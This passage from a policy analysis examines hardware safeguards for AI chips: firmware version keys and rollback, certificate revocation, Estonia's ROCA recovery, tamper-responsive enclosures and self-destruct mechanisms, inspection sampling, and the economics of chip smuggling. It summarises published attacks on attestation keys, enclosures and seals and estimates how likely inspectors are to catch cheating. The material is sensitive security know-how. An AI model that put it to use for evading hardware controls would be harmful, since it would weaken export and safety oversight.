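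value for version 254 = hash(seed)

value for version 253 = hash(value for version 254)

A chip with version 3 firmware gets the value that results from 252 hashes. Suppose an attacker breaks version 3 and copies that value. Recovery then has four steps:

1. AMD releases corrected firmware, numbered version 4.
2. The owner installs it and restarts the server. The boot ROM now hashes the seed only 251 times, passes on the result and blocks access to the seed until the next restart.
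3. The chip derives a new attestation key from the result. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS* (2025) describes how a verifier can fetch a separate certificate for each version.
4. The verifier accepts reports signed with the version 4 key and refuses those signed with the version 3 key.

Hashing the version 4 value once more produces the version 3 value, but nobody knows how to reverse a hash, so the attacker cannot calculate the new key. AMD repeats the process for three layers of updatable code, each with its own version number. The owner may still be able to reinstall version 3, but a verifier that follows the fourth step will detect it.

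This scheme helped AMD deal with a boot ROM flaw, disclosed in 2021, in its Milan server processors. AMD could not correct the ROM or stop owners from reinstalling the firmware that exposed the flaw, so it raised the version number so that an attacker would get only the key for the lowest version. Shen and Qin consider this response cryptographically effective. However, they found that AMD had blocked the old firmware from reading the fuses that hold the seed but not from writing to them, and they used that write access to recover the seed.

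AMD received a report of the problem in April 2026 and replied three weeks later that it saw no need to act, because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. This answer is weak because version numbers are meant to keep new attestation reports trustworthy after the old firmware is broken.

Intel may have a similar problem with some processors. heise's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Mark Ermolov, of the Russian security company Positive Technologies, read one of SGX's two root keys from an Intel processor after several years of work. The article describes an attack as unlikely, but raising a version number cannot shut out someone who has the secrets from which a chip derives all its later keys.

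### Intel's 12-month delay

Intel had carried out 21 recoveries of this kind by February 2026, according to its *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation*. Some fixes can take effect while a server is running, although an SGX operator has to close every enclave first. Others require a restart and new start-up firmware from the server's manufacturer. Intel also issues new certificates and reference data, which verifiers use to decide whether a server is up to date.

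A verifier can request the new data immediately, but the default setting supplies it 12 months later. Intel published the data for its 21st round on February 10, 2026, so verifiers on the default setting will not receive it until February 10, 2027. Until then, they can rate a server as up to date even if it lacks the latest fixes. Intel recommends a grace period because immediately refusing outdated machines could cut off a large share of a service's users.

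The delay is reasonable for honest operators who are slow to update, but under a mandate it would give a dishonest owner a year to exploit a flaw that Intel had already announced. Outdated machines have leaked secrets before. SGX.Fail describes how researchers ran the film player PowerDVD on one such machine, extracted the machine's attestation keys and used them to obtain the keys that protect Ultra HD Blu-ray discs.

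### Revoking a key

A manufacturer can also revoke a chip's certificate so that verifiers know to stop trusting it. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes an online service that checks in real time whether a device's certificate is still valid. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the company can also put a certificate on hold, in which case the attestation result includes a warning. If Nvidia has revoked a certificate in the GPU's chain, its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and replace it.

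Nvidia also restricts firmware downgrades. Its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that Nvidia does not support going back to version 1.7.1 or earlier for customers who use its Secure AI features on HGX Hopper servers with firmware 1.8.0 or later. A regulator would need to know whether the hardware blocks the older versions or Nvidia only advises against them.

Revocation works well when a key leaks through a mistake the maker has since corrected, but badly when the attacker can repeat the theft. Even if Intel revokes a key stolen with TEE.fail and the owner resets the processor, anyone with the same equipment could extract the new key. A user named Elod asked on Intel's forum how to recover from such a theft (*How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*), noting that an attacker could take the key from a second-hand processor months or years before its new owner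 installed it. The question had received no reply by November 2025.

Intel offered no fix for the underlying weakness because it considers these memory-bus attacks outside its threat model. Buying a newer server would not have helped, because the attack by Chuang and colleagues affected Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and its Xeon 6 line. The earlier attacks that year had affected the third generation.

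### How Estonia replaced its identity card keys

Estonia carried out one of the best-documented recoveries from a hardware flaw. People use the chip in the country's identity cards to log in to public services and banks, and to sign documents. In 2017, the ROCA flaw affected about 800,000 of these cards in a country of 1.3 million people. The flaw let attackers calculate private keys from public ones.

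| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 30, 2017 | Researchers tell Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) |
| September 5 | RIA tells the public |
| October 25 | Corrected software is ready |
| October 31 | Mass renewal begins and immediately runs into technical problems |
| November 3 | The police suspend the certificates of 760,000 cards |
| Early December | About 330,000 cards have new certificates |
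| March 31, 2018 | Renewal ends, with 494,000 cards renewed |
| April 1 | The government permanently revokes the remaining certificates |

The warning came from the researchers. RIA complained in its review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), that neither the card's suppliers nor the international warning systems had alerted it. The manufacturer, Gemalto, claimed to have warned Estonia in June, but the prime minister denied this. RIA's first public statement, *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), described the risk as theoretical and said all the cards' functions remained valid.

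Revoking the certificates at once would have disrupted health and tax services, government document exchange and financial transactions, according to *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020), a thesis based on interviews with 41 experts involved in the case. The government also faced a deadline of October 30, when the researchers planned to publish their method.

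The faulty code was in the part of the chip that generated RSA keys. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by the Estonian technology company Cybernetica, explains that the chip could also generate keys for elliptic curve cryptography, which the flaw did not affect. Engineers wrote an update that switched the cards to this method. Each card generated its new private key internally, as Estonia's rules for legally binding signatures required. Cybernetica estimated that physically replacing the cards would have taken at least a year.

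Estonia could deliver the update because people with a card reader could already renew their certificates from home. The University of Tartu counts this as the third wave of remote updates to the cards. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that the system was not ready for so many renewals at once, and that the police extended their opening hours and set up temporary service points in shopping centres. Suspending the certificates before revoking them stopped attackers from using the old keys while giving cardholders five months to renew.

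People renewed 95% of the cards they used electronically, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), and RIA knew of no misuse. The recovery cost RIA €1,115,616, according to ERR News' *ID card crisis cost Information System Authority €1 million*. That is about €2.26 per renewed card and excludes the costs of the police, who demanded €20 million from Gemalto. The police later rejected a settlement in which Gemalto would have paid half the direct expenses, according to ERR News' *PPA say no to ID card compromise, Gemalto still hope for accord*.

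Biometric Update's *Thales develops upgradeable eID for Estonia* reports that Estonia's newest ID cards also allow upgrades without physical replacement. An AI chip could likewise include a second signature method in case the first fails.

### Revoked chips can still calculate

Estonians renewed their ID cards because cards with suspended certificates could not be used for online services. Unrenewed cards remained valid as identity and travel documents because those uses did not depend on the chip's keys. Most of an AI chip's value also does not depend on its attestation key. If Nvidia revoked a smuggled GPU's certificate, cloud customers and regulators would stop trusting its reports, but the smuggler could keep training models on it.

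A smuggler also has no reason to install an update that fixes a flaw in the chip's licence check. Expiring licences would change this if the regulator renewed them only for chips running the corrected version. Under Petrie's example of a weekly licence, a chip without the update would stop working within seven days. Petrie and Aarne suggest that renewal could also depend on auditors receiving evidence of how the owner had used the chip.

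FlexHEG would require regular updates, for example every three months, which would have a similar effect. Petrie and colleagues would make the interval adjustable, so that whoever controls the rules could shorten it in an emergency.

Both methods can fail because the flaw may let the owner switch off the deadline. If the manufacturer announces a flaw and releases the fix the day after an owner has installed the previous update, the owner has almost three months to break the chip and load firmware that ignores all future deadlines. A weekly deadline would shorten this window to a few days, but neither interval would help if the owner had found the flaw first and kept it secret.

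### What compulsory updates cost

Routine updates need not take much computing time. If each one stopped a GPU for half an hour, four updates a year would take two hours, or 0.02% of the year, and weekly updates would take 0.3%. A faulty update that stopped a data centre for three days would take 0.8%. For comparison, Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that developers could normally accept a 1–2% increase in cost, or 5% if regulations required it.

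A long failure of the update service would be much more serious. If the service lost its signing key or suffered a cyberattack, every chip would stop once its deadline passed. The update interval limits the time for repairs as well as the attacker's time. Under a three-month rule, chips that had just updated could keep running for three months without the service, but others might have only a day left.

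Owners would also depend on whoever signed the updates. Companies that use Nvidia's attestation already depend on its servers, and Nvidia announced that these services would require an access key from August 15, 2025. A customer who loses access to attestation can't check a GPU, but without compulsory updates the GPU itself would stop working. A country that imported its AI chips might reasonably see this as a threat to its data centres, even if it did not intend to break the rules.

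### A flaw discovered in year two

The consequences of a flaw depend heavily on whether the maker can fix it in firmware. Suppose a maker sells 100,000 chips a year, each with a useful life of five years, and researchers discover a flaw at the end of year two.

If the flaw is in firmware and a fix takes eight weeks, as it did in Estonia, a three-month update rule would bring every compliant chip up to date within about five months. If updates were optional, some owners might run the faulty version for the rest of the chip's life.

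If the flaw is in the boot ROM, the maker has to design new chips. Suppose these arrive two years later, which is within Petrie and Aarne's estimate of one to four years for changing all leading designs. The number of flawed chips in use then depends on whether the maker keeps selling the old design while customers wait:

| End of year | Flawed chips in use if sales continue until year four | Flawed chips in use if sales stop in year two |
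|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 5 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| 6 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| 7 | 200,000 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 |

If sales continue, flawed chips remain in use for seven years after the discovery. Stopping sales cuts this to five years but leaves customers without new chips of that model for two years.

The regulator could refuse to renew licences for the flawed chips, but if the flaw lets owners bypass the licence check, this would shut down only the compliant chips. The 200,000 chips in use at the end of year two would have an average of four useful years left. If each cost $30,000, with its value spread evenly over five years, shutting them all down would waste $4.8 billion worth of computing. A regulator might reasonably let known data centres keep using their chips under closer supervision, but that would do nothing about chips that smugglers already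 had.

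## Can sealed enclosures and inspection make up for weak chips?

If a chip cannot resist tampering by itself, its maker can seal it in an enclosure that detects intrusion, and a regulator can send inspectors to check for tampering. Banks have used such enclosures for decades, and nuclear inspectors have used seals for longer.

### The IBM 4758

The best commercial precedent is the IBM 4758, a card that banks plug into their computers to protect the keys behind customers' PINs. IBM launched it in August 1997, and in November 1998 it became the first device to earn a FIPS 140 certificate at level 4.

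Its enclosure was designed in response to attacks on earlier ones. Anderson describes how the first security modules cut the power to the key memory when someone opened the lid. Attackers could drill through the lid, so manufacturers set the electronics in a block of epoxy. A patient attacker could still scrape the epoxy away with a knife and place a probe on a chip. In the mid-1980s IBM wound thin wire around the electronics, so that cutting into the epoxy would break the wire and erase the keys. But an attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy until the wires showed, then bypass them. As late as 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov used acid to expose a running chip with this kind of protection.

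The 4758 has a plastic sheet with four overlapping, conductive zigzag tracks. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material, so an attacker has trouble finding the tracks. A sensing circuit erases the keys if a track breaks, and a battery keeps the circuit running when the card is unplugged. Other sensors react to cold and radiation, which can make memory keep its contents after the power goes off. Aluminium shielding under the sheet blocks side-channel signals.

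Keys can also leave a lasting trace in memory. Anderson reports that after one security module had held the same keys for years, about 90% of the relevant bits came back when someone switched the memory on again. Secure modules therefore keep moving their keys around in memory.

IBM has kept the basic design. Anderson writes that the later 4765 differs little from the 4758 apart from some bug fixes, and IBM (2023) describes a newer model, the 4770, that also meets level 4. NIST's *Certificate #4079*, for the 4769, is now on the historical list, but only because it expired.

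The best-known attack on the 4758 left the enclosure intact. Bond and Clayton (2001), in *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, showed that one dishonest bank employee could extract all the encryption keys held by IBM's cash-machine software. The software would export strong keys encrypted under weaker ones, and a $995 circuit board could find a weak key by trial and error. The employee also needed permission to combine parts of keys, about 20 minutes alone with the card and two days of computing. Clayton and Bond, in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, give the time with the card as 10 minutes. Petrie and Aarne cite this attack when they mention that researchers broke an older IBM device.

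IBM corrected the software in February 2002, three months after the attack became public. Arnold (2002), writing from IBM, said nobody had reported a real theft by this method. A sealed AI chip would have the same weak point, because its guarantee processor has to accept licences, updates and data from the owner. The owner could also try sequences of commands for years, whereas the bank employee had minutes with the card and risked discovery by colleagues.

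### Enclosures that contain the key

The 4758 stores its keys in memory and erases them when it detects an attack. A newer kind of enclosure derives the key from its own electrical properties, so damage to the enclosure destroys the key. Engineers call the source of such a key a physically unclonable function, or PUF.

Suppose a device measures the conductive mesh in its enclosure at four points and gets 12, 7, 15 and 9. It writes 1 for each reading above 10 and 0 for each one below, which gives the key 1010. If someone drills a hole that lowers the third reading to 6, the key becomes 1000 and no longer decrypts the device's data. Real keys are much longer. Readings drift with temperature and age, so the device has to correct the small errors this causes without correcting for a small hole.

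This kind of enclosure needs no battery, because the key does not exist while the power is off. But Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving the key can take seconds, while stopping some attacks requires a response within milliseconds. Adding continuous sensing to respond faster makes a battery necessary again.

The key also has to protect something the chip cannot work without. Petrie and Aarne suggest encrypting the firmware or the settings that tune the chip. But an attacker who obtained the firmware once could unlock every chip of that model, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. The key also passes through wires and registers while the chip uses it, and an attacker might read it there with a probe or a laser. Designers can try to place these circuits where nobody can reach them without first breaking the enclosure.

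### Sensing and disabling in the flexHEG design

Petrie and Aarne consider several ways for a flexHEG enclosure to detect intrusion. A circuit could measure the resistance or capacitance of a mesh in the walls, and other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and rapid temperature changes. Each sensor should be able to trigger the tamper response on its own, so that an attacker cannot disable them all in one place.

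Radio could protect a larger space. *Anti Tamper Radio* (2021) describes putting a transmitter and a receiver inside a computer. The signals bounce off everything in the case, so a new object changes the pattern that reaches the receiver and sets off an alarm. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) reports that this worked for a whole server and could detect needles less than a millimetre thick. It proposes adding a surface with adjustable reflections to address three remaining problems, including attacks on the radio signal. Petrie and Aarne note that the original tests used only metal probes, so they are weak evidence that the method would detect a plastic or glass tool.

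Davidad, in *flexHEG*, a talk from February 2025, says that a chip under physical attack should "fail bricked", meaning that it should become useless for computing as well as lose its data. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Capacitors charge during normal operation and release a damaging voltage into the chip. A manufacturer could add them to existing designs.
- Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently at high voltage. Thousands or millions of them across a chip could make it unusable, but the chipmaker would have to design them in.
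- Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy parts of the chip. This is the most experimental of the three.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a summary of a BSides Las Vegas talk, reports eight tests of a cruder method, using small explosive charges against Nvidia's P100 GPU. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect, depending partly on where the charge was. The tests didn't include a tamper sensor, so they show only that an explosive can destroy a GPU. A usable product would also need a container that makes it safe to ship and safe for technicians to work near.

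False alarms would be expensive because nobody can restore a chip with millions of closed antifuses. A bank, by contrast, can reload the keys into a module that erased them by mistake. If 100,000 chips each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, the owners would lose about 100 chips, worth $3 million at $30,000 each.

### Getting the heat out

A bank's security card can sit in a solid block of plastic, but Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cooler, all that heat has to pass through the wall:

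temperature difference = power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

If the wall were 0.1 mm of ordinary plastic, with a thermal conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, and 1,200 watts of heat passed through it over 1,600 mm² of chip, the temperature difference across it would be 1,200 × 0.0001 ÷ (0.2 × 0.0016) = 375 °C. That would destroy the chip. A ceramic that conducted heat 500 times better would add less than 1 °C, but the designer would still have to fit a reliable tamper sensor into a layer that thin.

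The enclosure could instead surround the cooler as well, which would normally mean letting air or liquid through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, and using radio sensing to detect damage to it. A liquid-cooled system could avoid running pipes through the wall by keeping its coolant in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passing the heat to a second loop at the wall.

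### Sealing a chip, a tray or a rack

A larger enclosure is easier to cool and quicker to design, because it doesn't have to fit tightly around a particular chip. But it contains more parts that may need repair, and one successful attack opens more chips. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, a tray holds four GPUs and a rack holds 72. Suppose each GPU has a 5% chance of needing repair in a year, and defeating one enclosure of any size costs $50,000:

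| What the enclosure contains | GPUs inside | Chance that at least one needs repair in a year | Enclosures to defeat for 10,000 GPUs | Attack cost per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 5% | 10,000 | $50,000 |
| A tray | 4 | 19% | 2,500 | $12,500 |
| A rack | 72 | 98% | 139 | About $700 |

An attacker to whom an unlocked chip is worth $30,000 would profit from breaking into trays and racks, but not from breaking into enclosures around single chips.

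Opening an enclosure for repairs also gives the owner a chance to tamper. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen it, and suggest including spare chips to cover failures. At a 5% annual failure rate, a sealed NVL72 rack would lose about 16 of its 72 GPUs over five years. It could work around the failed chips fairly easily because its GPUs connect through central switches. But Google's AI chips connect in a grid, so one failure disrupts the routes between the others.

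A manufacturer could also use both sizes, with a small enclosure on each chip and a larger one around the tray. The outer enclosure would make it harder to bring a tool such as an ion beam workstation close enough to attack the inner ones.

### How strong are the best enclosures?

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures, but they could not estimate what defeating each additional device would cost. They also mention rumours of US government projects with stronger protection than any commercial product. Davidad is more optimistic and argues that a designer should be able to list every physical route into an enclosure and block each one. But he calls the physical security of hardware "less clearly possible" than software without exploitable bugs.

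There seem to be no published independent tests of enclosures for current AI accelerators. The company TamperSec is developing such an enclosure. In a recruitment post, jonathan h says the product prevents chip changes as small as a nanometre, but TamperSec does not appear to have published evidence for this.

### Seals and cameras

An enclosure that only has to show evidence of tampering is easier to build, because it needs neither a battery nor a way to destroy the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing methods to AI data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years.

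One model comes from nuclear safeguards, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has long used metal seals with unique scratches inside the cap. Inspectors photograph the scratches before attaching the seal and check them against the photographs after removing it. An attacker has to open and close the seal without leaving a mark, or copy it accurately enough to fool the inspectors.

Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory showed that attackers could often do this with simple tools. Petrie and Aarne cite the team's work and acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but they think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips undetected. Expensive technology does not guarantee a better seal. Anderson opens his chapter on tamper resistance with Johnston's rule that the more high technology a security device contains,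 the less careful thought has gone into it.

Cameras can record who approaches a rack between inspections, so an attacker has to defeat both the seal and the camera. Data centres already have cameras, but the cameras belong to the owner. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could access. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for shielded racks and entrances that stop one person from following another through the door. These measures protect AI models from thieves. A mandate must also prevent tampering by the owner, so somebody else would have to guard the doors or monitor the guards.

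### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors cannot take apart every chip in a large data centre, but a random sample can reveal widespread cheating. Let f be the fraction of chips that the owner has altered, d the chance that inspectors notice an alteration when they examine an altered chip, and n the number of chips they examine. Each examination exposes the owner with probability fd, so:

chance of catching the owner at least once = 1 − (1 − fd)ⁿ

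If the owner has altered 1% of the chips and inspectors examine 300 at random without ever missing an alteration, the chance that they find at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If they miss half the alterations in the chips they examine, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%, and they would have to examine about 600 chips to get back to 95%.

The result depends much more on the number of altered chips. For a data centre with 10,000 chips and a sample of 300:

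| Altered chips | Chance of detection if inspectors never miss | Chance if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 26% | 14% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching an owner who wants to hide a large training run, because that takes many chips, but poor at catching one who wants to steal a protected model, which may require compromising only one device (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*).

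If ten altered chips stay in place and inspectors examine a fresh random sample of 300 every month, the chance of catching at least one rises from 26% after the first inspection to 97% after a year.

Inspectors also have to choose between examining many chips quickly and a few thoroughly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes inspections ranging from visual checks to opening servers, X-raying parts and destroying them for analysis. If the owner has altered 1% of the chips, a quick check of 300 chips that catches one alteration in ten has a 26% chance of finding at least one. Taking apart 30 chips and catching every alteration in them gives the same chance, but it is more disruptive and would destroy $900,000 worth of chips at $30,000 each.

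The formula assumes that inspectors' mistakes are independent. If their method cannot detect a particular alteration, d is zero for every chip and a larger sample does not help. If there were a 50% chance that the owner had found such an alteration, the inspectors' chance of success could not exceed 50%, even if they detected everything else perfectly. MIRI is unsure whether inspectors or attackers would have the advantage when a state hides hardware deep inside a component.

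But an owner who wants to cheat secretly cannot be sure what inspectors would miss. The owner loses if caught even once, unlike an attacker in most computer security, who needs the defender to make only one mistake. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses a model of secret cheating from cryptography. In its simplest form, cheating is deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. At a 95% chance of detection, the penalty needs to be only slightly larger than the gain, but at 26% it has to be nearly four times as large. This does not deter a state that is prepared to expel the inspectors and cheat openly.

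Sampling can also catch sabotage at the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one in every 1,000 finished devices. If a saboteur had altered 1,000 devices, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If the tests revealed only half of such alterations, the chance of discovery would fall to 39%. Aarne and Petrie would also assign finished devices to customers at random, so that the saboteur's allies could not buy the altered batch.

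### Watching the data centre's connections

Inspectors could also rely less on the chips by checking the data that enters and leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes all the data crossing a data centre's external connections. The inspectors keep the hashes and the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick a hash at random, and the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility that repeats the calculation. If the owner cannot explain the traffic, the inspectors know that something is wrong.

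The owner might still run a secret calculation, but would have trouble getting the results out. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's records for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would fill at most 1.26 billion gigabytes, and that the hard drives to store them would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. They had proposed a design for the device but had not built it.

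The method fails if the owner has another way to send data, such as a hidden radio or vibrations in the cooling pipes. MIRI proposes metal enclosures, jamming and sensors to limit these channels to a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, copying a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take about three and a half years. MIRI expects the parts to cost less than 1% of what the computers cost. However, it bases this estimate on three weeks of research and assumes that guards and inspectors control the site.

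### Why inspection cannot reach smuggled chips

All these methods require the inspectors to know where the chips are. If a company keeps 10,000 unaltered GPUs in its declared data centre and 1,000 altered ones in a secret warehouse, then f is zero in the place the inspectors visit, and they could take apart every chip there without finding anything wrong.

Inspectors can detect missing chips by choosing 300 serial numbers from a register, rather than chips from the racks, and asking the owner to produce the matching chips. If the owner has moved 1% of the registered chips elsewhere, the chance that at least one of the 300 is missing is again about 95%. The owner would also have to hand in broken chips, because otherwise it could claim that every missing chip had failed and been scrapped.

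Inspection works only if the registered owner still exists and lets the inspectors in. A smuggler can buy chips through a shell company and close it before the first visit. The register would also omit chips from a secret factory, and perhaps chips sold before registration began. Aarne and Petrie therefore propose that intelligence agencies look for hidden data centres, much as they do for secret nuclear programmes. Chips in a hidden data centre would keep running until an agency found it, unless their own hardware stopped them.

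## How strong must the hardware be, and against whom?

How strong the hardware must be depends on who holds the chip, what they want from it, and whether they have to hide what they are doing. A regulator can fine the owner of a chip in a registered data centre for breaking a rule, but if the chip has been smuggled, only its hardware can enforce the rule.

### Four adversaries

| Adversary | Aim | Means | Has to hide from |
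|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | Sell chips to buyers who cannot import them legally | Shell companies, false paperwork, hired technical help | Customs, prosecutors and the chipmaker |
| Company evading a domestic rule | Avoid a licence, a report or a limit on training | Its own engineers and thousands of chips | Its own government |
| State secretly helping its firms | Give them computing power that an agreement forbids | Chip laboratories, intelligence services, legal power over firms | Inspectors and other states |
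| State openly unlocking chips | Use every chip it holds | The same, on a larger scale | Nobody |

Ansari groups attackers into three tiers. Commercial actors mostly exploit flaws in firmware and licence checks, or disguise their work so that a monitor does not recognise it. Well-funded private groups in countries that tolerate them can also use side channels and voltage glitches. States can edit circuits and reverse engineer whole chips. Ansari asks only that breaking a rule cost the first two tiers more than obeying it, and that the hardware leave evidence of tampering by states.

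Ansari probably underrates commercial actors as attackers. Hobbyists have glitched the Xbox 360 since 2011, and faulTPM describes glitching AMD processors with less than $200 of equipment, so a company with thousands of GPUs could easily afford to try similar attacks.

The main adversary in Petrie's off-switch proposal is a secret private project with about $1 billion, which belongs in the middle tier. If the project bought 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, it would have $700 million left, or $70,000 per chip, to unlock them. Making 5,000 ion beam edits to each chip would cost about $83,000 in machine time, even if no edit ruined a chip. On those assumptions, the off-switch would stop the project, but only narrowly. A state could spend more, and Petrie adds that it might have helped design or manufacture the chip, or know of unpublished weaknesses in ciphers.

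### How many chips do smugglers move?

Nvidia now acknowledges that smuggling happens. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

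Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China are very uncertain. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases to estimate that smugglers took in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth $4.2 billion, and they would have provided about 10% of the AI training capacity that China acquired that year (with a range of 1% to 40%). The research organisation Epoch AI made two estimates, one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one of chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree, and their ranges overlap substantially.

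Recent chip-smuggling prosecutions involve large sums. In October 2026 a contractor tied to the US server maker Super Micro pleaded guilty in a case about $2.5 billion of servers diverted to China (Holloway (2026), *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case*). The company's co-founder denies the charges and is due to stand trial in March 2027. Also in October, police arrested the head of a California technology company over $300 million of servers that prosecutors say went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork (Uko (2026), *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, counts eleven people charged in four cases. The $974 million total is too small to include the full value of the Super Micro case.

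C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, lists direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions as one of three likely routes for restricted chips. A research university is more likely than a shell company to have people who could attack a chip.

Some Chinese developers can use advanced American chips without smuggling them. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, cited reports that they were remotely using such chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, mostly from domestic companies and from chips rented over the internet. A rented chip would pass any location check because it is where its owner said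 it would be.

### What would an attack add to the cost?

Accounts of the prosecutions describe false labels, false paperwork and front companies. The smugglers had no need to attack the chips, because the chips work as well in China as anywhere else. If future chips stopped working there, the money at stake would easily pay for the known attacks. Tarnovsky's work on a TPM would have cost about $200,000 commercially, which is less than 0.1% of the value of a $300 million shipment. The US intelligence project described in the Snowden documents had about $700,000 for each product it planned to attack, or about 0.2% of the value of the same shipment. Neither figure is for an AI chip, and breaking a well-designed one for the first time could cost far more. But even $50 million would be only 2% of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

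Laboratory time could be a bigger obstacle than money. If each of 140,000 chips needed six and a half hours on an ion beam workstation, as Tarnovsky's later TPMs did, the rental would cost about $91 million and the work would occupy 104 machines day and night for a year. A state could arrange that, but a smuggler would struggle to do it unnoticed. Neither would need the machines if the chips had a flaw that software could exploit.

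### Making smuggling less profitable

One position is that imperfect hardware is worth having if it makes cheating expensive enough. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose updating chips' firmware so that the chips check their location, need regular authorisation and switch themselves off in forbidden places. They write that these features are "not intended to achieve perfect security" and would supplement export controls by reducing the number of smuggled chips that work.

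The case for this is strong because the first version could use security features GPUs already have, and later generations could improve on it. The plan from Hendrycks and colleagues also does not require chips that can withstand a superpower. They expect rival powers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects, and want chip controls mainly to keep computing power from terrorist groups and small pariah states, few of which have a chip laboratory.

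Smugglers may not need to be able to find a flaw themselves, because a state could find one and pass it on, or a hobbyist could publish it. If all the chips share the same flaw, the lock may stop nearly all smugglers for two years and then almost none. The average number of chips stopped is therefore a poor guide to what a government can rely on.

Comparing the cost of cheating with the cost of compliance also makes more sense for some adversaries than for others. A company evading a domestic rule could obey it instead, but a buyer barred by export law from owning a chip has no legal way to get one. To deter that buyer, an attack has to cost more than the extra value of an unlocked chip over the next best option, such as renting one abroad or buying a Chinese chip. Closing the rental route would therefore make smuggled chips more valuable and require stronger hardware to protect them.

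Supporters of the Chip Security Act would require less of the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* defends location checks but opposes kill switches, so a smuggled chip would stop reporting its location but keep working. Location checks alone might deter a cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but not a smuggler.

### Could the control itself become a weakness?

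Nvidia has opposed built-in controls with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company is concerned about an outsider who attacks an honest owner, an adversary missing from the table above. If a regulator can stop every chip in a country by withholding licences, an enemy who destroys the regulator's keys can do the same. Petrie accepts the concern and requires that nobody be able to use the security blocks to stop legitimate work, leak data or alter calculations. Security components can also introduce flaws, as AMD's security processor did.

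This argument is much stronger against a kill switch than against a location check. A check that used the GPU's existing attestation key and secure boot would add some code but no way to turn the chip off. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the Act forbids kill switches, but under the clause it quotes, nobody may interpret the Act as requiring one. Nvidia could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and a later law could require one.

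The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, raised a different objection in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" (Newsroom America). Nvidia has since weakened the claim that tracking might be infeasible. On November 30 it said it would require non-US "neoclouds", younger cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs, to use its free Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

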